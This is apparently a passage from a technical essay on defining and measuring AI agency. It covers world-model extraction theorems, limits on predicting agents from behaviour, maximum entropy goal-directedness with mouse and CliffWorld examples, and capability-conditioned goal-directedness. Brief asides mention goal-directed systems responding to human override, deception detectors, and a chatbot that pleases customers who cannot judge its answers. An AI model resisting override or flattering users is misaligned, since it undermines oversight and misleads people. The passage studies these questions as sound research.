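regret = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy

In the umbrella problem, the prank left the student with a regret of 70 − 35 = 35 units. The theorem concerns agents that know what has changed, so somebody would have to tell her about the prank. Being told makes her task easier, but the theorem also covers agents that cope without being told, because they could cope equally well if they were told and ignored the information.

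The agent must have low regret under every intervention in a large set. The set includes fixing a variable at some value, changing it by a rule that ignores other variables (such as turning every sunny forecast into a rainy one), hiding information that the agent normally sees, and choosing at random between such interventions.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect any other variable that matters to its utility. This holds in the umbrella problem, because taking an umbrella does not change the weather, but not for the mouse on the ice, whose choice affects its position. The other assumption is that no single policy is best in every possible environment, since an agent with such a policy would not need to know anything about its surroundings. Even under these assumptions, there are rare exceptions. For example, an agent that maximises its average utility has no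 reason to react to a variable that changes only how much the utility varies around that average.

Under these assumptions, a zero-regret agent's policies determine the whole causal model. This model consists of the arrows and probabilities for every variable that influences the agent's utility, including variables the agent never observes.

### Finding the switch

The proof mixes two interventions under which the agent makes different choices. Suppose the student cannot see a forecast. A machine leaves the weather alone with probability q, which she knows, and otherwise makes it rain. The chance of rain is then 0.3q + (1 − q), or 1 − 0.7q.

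| q | Chance of rain | Take the umbrella | Leave it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 70 | 0 | Take it |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 52.5 | 35 | Take it |
| 0.67 | 0.53 | 46.7 | 46.7 | Either |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 42 | 56 | Leave it |
| 1 | 0.30 | 35 | 70 | Leave it |

An observer who knows her utility function but nothing about the local climate can work out that she should be indifferent when the chance of rain is 8/15. He tries different values of q and sees that she switches at q = 2/3. At that point 1 − q × P(no rain) = 8/15, so P(no rain) = 7/15 ÷ 2/3 = 0.7. He has inferred from her utilities and choices that the chance of rain is 0.3.

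The observer uses further switches to find the causal arrows. If someone forces the forecast to be rainy and tells her, she still switches at 2/3, so the forecast does not affect the weather. To test whether the weather affects the forecast, the observer lets her see the forecast. With probability q the machine keeps the day dry and leaves the forecast alone, and otherwise it causes rain and forces the forecast to be rainy. On days when she sees a rainy forecast, she switches at q = 0.897, which implies that 10 per cent of dry days have a rainy forecast. A similar mixture shows that 60 per cent of wet days do, so the weather affects the forecast. Both figures match Gao's original table.

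If the student is not perfect, the observer can only narrow the chance of a dry day to a range. With a regret of up to 3 units, she might switch anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.70, so he would put the chance between 0.67 and 0.73. With a regret of up to 30 units, he could say only that it was at least 0.49. Richens and Everitt proved that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, though the observer may miss weak causal arrows. They also proved a converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out a policy with low regret. They tried the procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, using simulated policies rather than trained systems.

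### From new environments to new goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that stay in one environment but pursue many goals. Here a world model is a set of estimates of how likely each next state is, given the current state and the agent's action. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, the transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent's actions can affect its environment, unlike in the earlier theorem.

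A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen at some point and turning on the dishwasher immediately afterwards, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of some transition, an observer can estimate it from the agent's policy with an error of at most:

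√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, say there is a 0.75 probability that the ice carries the mouse the way it chose. If the mouse does as well as possible on all goals of up to 101 steps, the error in the estimate of that probability is at most 0.061. If the mouse succeeds only half as often as it could, the bound rises to 0.087, but with the same success rate on goals of up to 1,001 steps, it falls to 0.027. An agent can therefore fail often and still reveal an accurate model, if it has some competence at very long tasks.

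Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is competent only at goals for the next step, no procedure can derive a useful bound on the probabilities of its actions' outcomes from its behaviour. For example, if the agent turns right whenever its goal is to be on the right, an observer learns that turning right is at least as likely to get it there as turning left, but not whether the probability of arriving is 0.51 or 0.99.

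### Reading a model out of a policy

The researcher extracts a probability by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot mouse that follows instructions will try to go right ten times, returning to the middle square after each try. It bets that the ice will carry it right at most k times by first turning left, or more than k times by first turning right. This first turn only registers the bet and isn't one of the ten tries.

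| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.78 | Right |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Right |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | Left |

The mouse changes its first turn when k reaches 8. The algorithm subtracts a half from 8 and divides by the number of trials, which gives 7.5 ÷ 10 = 0.75, the true probability. A mouse with a failure rate of 10 per cent could turn left at k = 7 and stay within that rate, because 0.474 is just over nine tenths of 0.526. The estimate would then be 0.65.

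For their experiments, Richens and colleagues used a simpler version, in which the agent bets on a run of successes or a run of failures. The mouse would rather bet on two failures in a row (probability 0.063) than on ten successes (0.056), but prefers ten successes to three failures (0.016). Solving P^10 = (1 − P)^2.5 gives an estimate of 0.72 for P, the probability of success.

They tested this in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

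| Steps of experience | Mean error, goal depth 10 | Mean error, goal depth 100 | Mean error, goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The errors still fell at about the rate in the theorem as the agents became competent at longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough.

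Guessing that every probability is zero gives a baseline for these figures. If the average covers all 20 possible next states, this guess has a mean error of 0.05, because the 20 true probabilities add up to 1. If the average covers only the outcomes that can occur, the mean error is at least 0.2. The best agents beat both baselines, but the least experienced ones beat only the second.

A more serious limitation is that the agents already contained explicit world models. Each agent learned a table of probabilities and used it to calculate its bets. The extraction algorithm received only the bets, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model known to be there, but not that a system trained without an explicit model acquires one.

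### How far observed behaviour constrains new behaviour

Both extraction procedures need data on an agent's choices in a great many situations. Engineers more often have records from one setting and want to know what a system will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out what an observer can infer from such records. They assume that the system maximises expected utility according to some causal model, that the observer can measure this utility, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the observed setting. They call a system *grounded* if its model meets this last condition. The observer can then rule out a decision in the new setting if no causal model that fits the records would lead the system to make it.

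In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and an observer wants to predict its choice for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the records, 40 per cent of patients already had that level. All of them did well on treatment 1, and half did well on treatment 0. Nobody knows how the other 60 per cent would respond at that blood pressure. Treatment 1 could help all of them and treatment 0 none, or the other way round. The AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage could therefore lie anywhere between 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Because it could be negative or positive, the observer cannot rule out either treatment, even though the AI is competent and she has unlimited records.

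If 80 per cent of patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, the range would be 0.8 − 0.4 ± 0.2, or 0.2 to 0.6. She could then predict that the AI would choose treatment 1. Records from several settings can also narrow the range, as can knowledge of the causal structure. Weaker assumptions widen it:

| What the observer assumes | Possible advantage of treatment 1 |
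|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and she knows exactly what changed | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The AI pursues its own measure of health, which is positive for at least 90% of patients who do well | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| She knows only that something about blood pressure has changed | −1 to 1 |

The last row is a general result that if neither the AI nor the observer knows how some part of the environment has changed, the observer can't rule out any decision by the AI, however much of its past behaviour they have seen. Bellot and colleagues similarly proved that, under one common definition, no record of an AI's behaviour can show that it believes its decision is unfair to someone. The definition says that an AI has this belief if it expects that the outcome would have been different had the person belonged to another group.

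These bounds also apply to the mouse that has followed the cheese but never encountered different ice. A definition of agency cannot supply information missing from the records, so predicting the mouse's choice on new ice requires more experiments or more assumptions about what it has learned.

### Competence or agency

The extraction theorems may not be about agency at all. Richens and colleagues define an agent as a policy that achieves many goals with at most a certain failure rate, without reference to beliefs, intentions or adaptation. A lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and history would qualify, and the proof would apply to it. They acknowledge that the theorem shows only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The conference proceedings version is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but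 "contain" would describe the result more accurately than "need".

The bets make the role of competence especially clear, because after its first turn the robot mouse only has to keep trying to go right, and the only difficulty is judging which bet is more likely to win. Requiring an agent to do well on all such bets is very nearly requiring it to know the probability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they cannot fully see. The proof covers even an agent to which every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains this odd result by noting that the best policy for the test goals is to move at random after the first step, and that the goals depend on the world only through the probability in question. Such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing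 that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

Competence also differs from agency in the ordinary sense. A bad chess player may be trying hard to win, but the theorems imply little about what that player knows. A system can also meet Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent by adapting its policy to a single change, and the theorems do not apply to such a system.

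But the idea of agency helped determine which kind of competence to study. *Robust agents learn causal world models* starts from Kenton and colleagues' idea of an agent and examines what it takes to adapt well. Someone who equated competence with a high score in a fixed environment would have had no reason to look for the points where the agent's choices switch. A concept defined by competence might also be worth some loss of similarity to the ordinary one, as *piscis* was. Competence is easier to measure than belief, and Richens and colleagues did not have to assume that their agent has consistent preferences.

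The bounds on prediction depend more on agency than the extraction theorems do. In the medical example, the observer can rule out a treatment only because she assumes that the AI chooses whichever treatment is best according to its model. If she assumed only that the AI had accurate beliefs about the old patients, it could give the new ones any treatment. The extraction theorems would still hold with "policy with a low failure rate" in place of "agent" throughout.

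In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. They proved, under strong assumptions, that the best regulator of a system responds to each of its states in a fixed way. People often take this to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, but a regulator that did the same thing in every state would meet that condition without having a model in any useful sense. The newer theorems avoid this fault because they recover actual probabilities, with a limit on the error.

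### Trained agents

No deployed system exactly meets these assumptions. A chatbot's environment has no finite list of states, its customers change over time, and it cannot see most of what matters about them. Nobody could check its regret under every intervention on their incomes, moods and beliefs. Researchers have removed some of the restrictions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the causal theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. The 2026 paper considers agents that are not told about a change and must remember what they learn about it.

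The best evidence from trained systems comes from *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), which used agents trained without an explicit world model. These agents learn Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from taking each action in each state. The researchers extracted a world model from the Q-values of an agent controlling Reacher, a simulated robot arm, and then trained a new policy entirely inside that model. The original agent had been trained only on goals about the arm's position, but the new policy was close to optimal on three goals the original agent had never seen.

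They also varied the size of the agents' networks. Agents that earned more reward contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. The theorems would lead us to expect this pattern, and it appeared in agents trained on only four goals, although the guarantee for continuous environments like this one requires infinitely many. But the method uses the agent's internal estimates, which contain more information than its choices. The correlation also does not show that competence requires an accurate model, since larger networks might learn everything better.

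### Results, theory, procedure and prediction

On the first of the four tests, these theorems do better than any result about deception or intention. Nobody could tell from the definition of regret that a single choice about an umbrella would reveal how the weather affects the forecast. Together, the two extraction theorems also imply that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals, which surprised Richens and colleagues. An agent that knows how often each combination of weather and forecast occurs can plan for any goal in an unchanged world, and doesn't need to know which of the two causes the other until someone interferes.

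The causal theorem's link with established theory is just as useful. Statisticians already knew that they usually cannot tell from records of two variables which one causes the other. Together with the theorem, this implies that no training method can guarantee low regret under every intervention if it has only such records and no further assumptions. A developer can use this to reject a proposed method before building anything, or to see that she needs experimental data.

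The extraction algorithms can be applied to new cases, and the same one works on any policy that accepts the right goals, but they require many questions. Even the 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and finding each switch takes several questions. The original bets were also complicated to state, because ten trials have 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes. Cifuentes reduced each question to a choice between two sequences and obtained an error that shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

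The evidence on prediction is weaker. In the Reacher experiment, a policy was trained inside each agent's extracted model and tested on unseen goals. Its performance had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the agent's reward on its training goals. A researcher could therefore have ranked the extracted models almost perfectly from the training rewards alone, without extracting any of them. The models contain far more detail than a single score and might predict which goals an agent will fail at, but the experiment compared agents by their overall performance.

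## Goal-directedness as predictability from a utility function

The theorems about world models apply only to agents that perform well. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024, scores policies at every level of competence. It builds on Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

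### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict a system's behaviour. We can apply the laws of physics to its parts. We can assume it works as its designer intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. Or we can take the intentional stance and expect it to act on the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation.

We often need very little information to use the intentional stance. Suppose we hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone dear to her, who is bringing the boss to dinner. She asks them to buy wine on the way. We can predict that a car will arrive within the hour, carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian with a perfect knowledge of physics could make the same prediction from the movements of particles, but would have to calculate every turn and near-collision on the route.

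Dennett held that any system we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires. To show that this doesn't include everything, he considered the lectern in his lecture room. We could correctly predict that it won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it wouldn't move, and chose the belief and desire to fit. The intentional stance doesn't help us predict the lectern any better, whereas it is often the only practical way to predict people.

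Anyone can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but Dennett thought that how well it works is an objective fact. He accepted that two interpretations of a person might occasionally work equally well, and that there would then be no further fact about which was right.

### From a goal to a prediction

To measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, we need to know exactly what behaviour to expect from a system with that goal. MacDermott and colleagues work this out using the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, so it is highest when all the options are equally likely. Among all the policies that earn a given average utility, they pick the one with the highest entropy, which achieves that average but is otherwise as random as possible. It would be simpler to predict that the system always takes the best action, but a single mistake would refute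 that prediction.

Doing this for every average utility that some policy could earn produces the maximum entropy policy set. The score of a policy π for a utility function U comes from whichever member π′ of that set predicts it best:

MEG(π, U) = maximum over π′ of the average, when π acts, of the sum over decisions of [log π′(action | observation) − log(1 ÷ number of possible actions)]

The first logarithm scores the prediction made from the goal, and the second scores a guess that every action is equally likely, so MEG measures how much the goal improves prediction over chance.

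In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. It gets 1 unit of utility if it reaches the cheese and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.6. For a single decision, every policy in the set has the form:

probability of an action = exp(β × its expected utility) ÷ sum of exp(β × expected utility) over all actions

The number β is called the rationality parameter. If β is zero, the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows, the mouse chooses the better action more reliably. To match this mouse, we need exp(β) ÷ [exp(β) + exp(−β)] = 0.8, which gives β = log 2 (natural logarithm). The average log-probability of the prediction is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable,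 so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

We can read these scores as amounts of evidence. If the first mouse reaches the cheese in 16 trials out of 20, that result is about 47 times as likely under the prediction as under random choice. If the second succeeds in all 20, the ratio is more than a million. Orseau and colleagues' test for agents also compares explanations of behaviour, but it compares an agent with a device that follows a rule, rather than with random choice.

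A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, with β = −log 2. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. They note that anyone who disagrees can put a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than chance.

Often nobody knows what utility function a system might have. A researcher can then choose a set of variables, consider every utility function that depends only on them, and take the highest score that any of these functions gives. The table shows this score for five mice and three choices of variables.

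| Mouse | Whether it gets the cheese | Square where it ends up | That square and the cheese's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Avoids the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always turns right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always turns right gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would, so the goal of getting cheese does not help predict its moves. The goal of reaching the right-hand square predicts them perfectly.

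### Three requirements and a theorem

MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG has three properties they had chosen in advance. The first is that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant, does not change the score. Simpler methods lack this property. For example, MEG adapts a technique from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's goal from its behaviour. If we insert a known utility function directly into that technique, the mouse that always goes to the cheese gets a log-probability of −0.13 when the utilities are 1 and −1, and −0.018 when they are 2 and −2. Doubling the utilities makes the mouse seem keener on the cheese, even though utility has no natural unit.

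The second property is that MEG lies between zero and the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of possible actions. A random policy scores zero, and a policy that is uniquely best or uniquely worst gets the maximum. The original proof that MEG is never negative was invalid, and the researchers replaced it after a reader pointed this out. The new proof uses the fact that the random policy always belongs to the maximum entropy set, so the best prediction from the set is at least as good as chance.

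The third property is that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect.

These results confirm that MEG behaves as intended, but other measures would have the same properties. The square of MEG, for example, would also stay the same when the utility function is rescaled, be lowest for random policies, and be zero for any utility function the system cannot affect. The argument for choosing MEG over these alternatives is based on the principle of maximum entropy.

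The theorem on pseudo-terminal goals applies when a system's decisions are related to a later outcome only through a set of earlier variables. The system must then be at least as goal-directed towards the earlier variables as towards the later outcome. To prove this, MacDermott and colleagues give each earlier state a utility equal to the average utility of what follows it. Every policy then has the same average utility under the new function as under the old one, so both give the same predictions. A system with a goal for next week must therefore also appear to have one for tomorrow, and an evaluator need not wait a week to find evidence of goal-directedness.

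The evaluator does have to include everything about tomorrow that matters. In the table, the mouse that always goes to the cheese scores zero when the only variable is the square it ends up in, because it goes left on some days and right on others. Adding the cheese's position raises its score to 0.69. But the mouse that always turns right also scores 0.69 for those two variables, though it has no goal of getting cheese. A high score for tomorrow is necessary for a system to have a goal for next week, but does not show that it has one.

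### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG for policies in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right. The squares between them along the top row are a cliff, and at each step wind has a 30 per cent chance of pushing the agent one square further up than it intended. The agent gets 10 units for being in the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

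In the first experiment, the agent made a random move with some fixed probability and the best move otherwise. The researchers scored each policy using the environment's reward as the utility function. They also trained a small neural network to find the utility function over squares that best predicted the policy.

| Chance of a random move | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best function found |
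|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the moves become random. The agent's average reward would presumably have ranked most of these policies the same way, so the experiment is more a check on the method than evidence that MEG adds something.

In the second experiment, every policy was optimal, but the goal covered between one and four squares.

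| Squares in the goal | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the environment's reward mostly fell as the goal grew, although it rose slightly at four squares. More policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying. The other score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path much better than the environment's reward did. All four agents performed as well as possible, so MEG differs from performance here.

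The first row also shows a limit of the search. The environment's reward is itself a function of the squares, so the best such function should score at least 37.8, but the network reached only 34.3. The search can get stuck on a function that no small change improves, so its scores are lower bounds on the best possible score.

Across the two experiments, an optimal agent scored 37.8 for the one-square goal, while one that made a tenth of its moves at random scored only 2.4. The likely reason is that MEG allows for incompetence but assumes that serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones, as they are under a maximum entropy policy. The second agent's random moves took it towards the cliff as readily as anywhere else.

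### Variables, settings and cost

MEG gives the same score whether or not the modeller has labelled some variables as mechanisms, a step that the definition in *Discovering Agents* requires.

The researcher still has to choose which variables the goal can depend on. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. If the researcher leaves out the variable the system pursues, the score will be misleadingly low.

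The score also depends on which observations the model includes. Suppose the 80 per cent mouse cannot see the cheese and always follows a smell that comes from the correct side 80 per cent of the time. If the model leaves out the smell, the mouse scores 0.19. If the model includes it as the mouse's observation, the mouse always takes the best action given what it knows, and scores 0.69. A low score can therefore result from a poor sense of smell rather than a weak desire for cheese. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate these causes by measuring a system's capabilities first.

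MEG also depends on where a system spends its time. Suppose two mice start at a junction. The left turn leads to a corridor with 100 further choices, and both mice would go to the cheese at each one. The right turn leads to a similar corridor, where both would wander at random. The mice differ only at the junction, where the first turns left and the second turns right, yet the first scores about 69 and the second less than 1.

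Researchers can calculate MEG only if they can run other policies in the same environment to find out how much utility those would achieve, so records of behaviour alone are not enough. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, but they warn that the calculation may be intractable for large systems.

Xu and Rivera proposed a related measure that does not depend on finding one best utility function. They compare two ways in which a policy might have arisen:

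goal-directedness = P(policy | someone picked a random reward function and found a near-optimal policy for it) ÷ P(policy | someone picked a policy at random)

A policy gets little credit for suiting one contrived reward function, because that function is only one of many. In a variant, the first method uses reward functions that are close to zero almost everywhere, which favours policies that plan ahead. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate these ratios in 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed where it was. Policies that the classifiers rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and could reach more states. But Xu and Rivera had no independent way to tell which policies were goal-directed, so the classifiers' success shows only that the two kinds of policy differ.

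### Missing cheese and black holes

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that MEG fails in some simple cases. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, and wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. They conclude that, without some qualification, any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

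The calculation gives the opposite result. If there is no cheese, every policy gives the mouse the same utility. The random policy has the highest entropy, so it is the only policy in the maximum entropy set. The prediction is therefore no better than chance, and MEG is zero for every mouse. In a footnote, Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the score is zero but object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. The behaviours are equal only because none of them is goal-directed. A score of zero means the same thing here as in a grid where a mouse could have scored 0.69.

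They also imagine a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. It has only one possible action, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so its score is zero too.

Their third case replaces the cheese with a black hole that the mouse reaches whichever way it turns. They suggest that the result depends on how we model the situation, because the mouse's choices lead to different states. If those states have the same utility, every policy again does equally well and MEG is zero. Under a utility function that rewards the left-hand route, a mouse that always went left would score 0.69, but that score would be for the goal of going left rather than the goal of reaching the black hole.

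These cases show that MEG cannot distinguish a mouse that wants cheese when there is none from a mouse that does not care about cheese, though they do not refute the measure. MacDermott and colleagues accept this limitation, and say that a lack of evidence for a goal does not always mean that there isn't one.

### Which goal, and whose?

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese or any food, and may want to eat it now or just to have it. If all the food in the grid is cheese, "get cheese" and "get food" assign the same utility to every outcome, so they get the same score. Adding detail to the list of variables never lowers the score, because it only adds to the utility functions the researcher can choose from.

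The same problem arises with a chatbot trained on customers' ratings. As long as customers can judge its answers, the goal of helping them and the goal of pleasing them may predict the same behaviour. The predictions differ when a customer cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Engineers can test that case, just as they could offer the mouse some bread, but each experiment rules out only some of the possible goals. Kosoy's definition instead penalises complicated utility functions. This favours simple goals over detailed ones, but it does not settle which of two equally simple goals is right.

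A different difficulty arises when agents interact. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse heads away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell, and the first may have anticipated that reasoning. MacDermott and colleagues defined MEG for a single decision-maker, so applying it to one mouse means treating the other as part of the environment.

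In the war game, for example, we can calculate the defender's score by assuming that the attacker still attacks only after a retreat. Defending is then the only best action for both types of defender, so always defending scores 0.69. But the calculation also depends on what other policies would earn. Always retreating would earn 0.1 units if the attacker kept attacking, and 2.1 if the attacker stopped after learning that strong defenders now retreat too. The definition does not determine which of these values to use, so the modeller has to decide. Existing methods for solving such games also quickly become impractical because the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

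Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing many agents in realistic simulations without attributing goals to them. They acknowledge that people's uses of AI keep changing, so today's simulations may not match future ones. They are right that a goal-directedness score describes the fit between a system and somebody's model of it. Dennett would have agreed, but added that the person who chooses the model doesn't decide how well it predicts.

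### Prediction in a new setting

Although MEG defines goal-directedness by prediction, it scores how well a utility function fits behaviour in the setting where the researcher measured it. When the utility function is unknown, the researcher picks the one that fits best, which is uncomfortably close to attributing to a lectern a desire to stay still because it stays still.

The effect appears even when only one number, β, is fitted. Suppose a random mouse reaches the cheese in 12 of 20 trials. Fitting β to those trials gives a score of 0.02, although the true score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues call estimates from a sample of behaviour unbiased, but the fitted score can never be negative, so a random mouse's estimates must be too high on average. The error shrinks with more trials. It could be much larger for a neural network that can represent many utility functions.

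A goal that fits perfectly in one setting may fail in another, so more data from the same setting would not solve the whole problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for a wide class of methods, a reward function inferred in one environment may recommend the wrong actions if the effects of actions change or the agent starts to value future rewards slightly differently. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that an observer can recover experts' reward function up to a constant by watching them in multiple environments, provided the environments differ in the right way and the experts are perfect. If the experts are only nearly perfect, the recovered function can still lead to very poor decisions in a new environment.

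Bellot and colleagues also showed that if an observer knows nothing about how a system's real goal relates to the one she measures, she cannot rule out any decision it might make in a new environment.

With animals, we can fill some of this gap from background knowledge. We assume that a dog wants food and company, and infer its beliefs from what it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that we have no comparable knowledge of language models' drives, so both their goals and their beliefs are uncertain. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that a theory that predicted an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Such a theory would be more demanding than MEG, because it would have to identify the goal before anyone had seen the behaviour.

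*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about how goal-directed systems respond to human override, cites formal measures of goal-directedness to show that the property can be defined and quantified. It notes that a high score shows only that some objective fits the behaviour, not that the objective is the agent's own. Its argument needs four further assumptions that a score alone does not provide.

A goal can predict a language model's behaviour well after some changes to its task and badly after others. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way across grids described in text. The researchers measured how often its moves were optimal instead of calculating MEG. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no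 significant difference to how often they were. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up this key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key. A utility function that rewards only reaching the goal would have predicted the model's behaviour well in the rotated grids, but it gives no reason to expect the model to prefer the path with the key.

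jbkjr notes that Dennett's stance can also fail when circumstances change, much as knowing what a computer is for will not tell us what it does in liquid helium. But Dennett expected more of complex systems than a good fit. He imagined giving a thermostat eyes, ears, some geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. Such a system would notice a change in its environment and adjust to it, which is close to Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG after interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, and leave this to future work.

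Recalculating the score would not be enough. Suppose a living mouse and a clockwork mouse each head for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so both score 0.19. The floor then becomes icy, and each mouse always slides in the opposite direction to the one it heads in. The living mouse learns to head away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time and still gets it as often as before. The clockwork mouse keeps heading for the cheese and now misses it 80 per cent of the time. Both still score 0.19, because MEG gives the same score for avoiding the cheese as for seeking it.

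A better test would keep the goal and the value of β from the ordinary floor and use them to predict behaviour on the ice. The predicted probability that a mouse will head away from the cheese is then 0.8. For the living mouse, the average log-probability under this prediction is 0.19 better than chance. For the clockwork mouse, it is 0.8 × log 0.2 + 0.2 × log 0.8 = −1.33, which is 0.64 worse than chance. The simpler rule that a mouse keeps heading for the cheese gets the same two scores with the mice swapped, so showing which predicts better would take experiments on many trained systems.

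## Goal-directedness as use of available capability

To distinguish a lack of interest in a goal from a lack of ability to reach it, Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues start, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by measuring what a system is able to do, then work out how much of that ability it uses. They define capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD) as:

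GD = (average performance − random average) ÷ (best average within its capabilities − random average)

Here the random average is what a system would get by choosing every action at random. A system that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does only as well as chance scores 0. A negative score means the system does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated its abilities.

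Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high. The best tower is 18 centimetres high, and a random pair averages 16. One model measures blocks well enough to average 17.8 but averages only 17.2, so its GD is (17.2 − 16) ÷ (17.8 − 16) = 0.67. Another measures so badly that it could average only 17, and it does. Its towers are shorter, but its GD is 1, which fits the intuition about the bad chess player.

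### Estimating capability from subtasks

Nobody can directly observe the best a model could have done. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues therefore split each task into parts and test the model on each part alone. They then simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every part as well as it did alone.

The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. If it measures an 8-centimetre block and a 9-centimetre block once each, it will get their order wrong about 20 per cent of the time. If it averages four readings of each, the error rate falls to about 5 per cent.

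| Task | What the model has to do | Parts tested alone |
|---|---|---|
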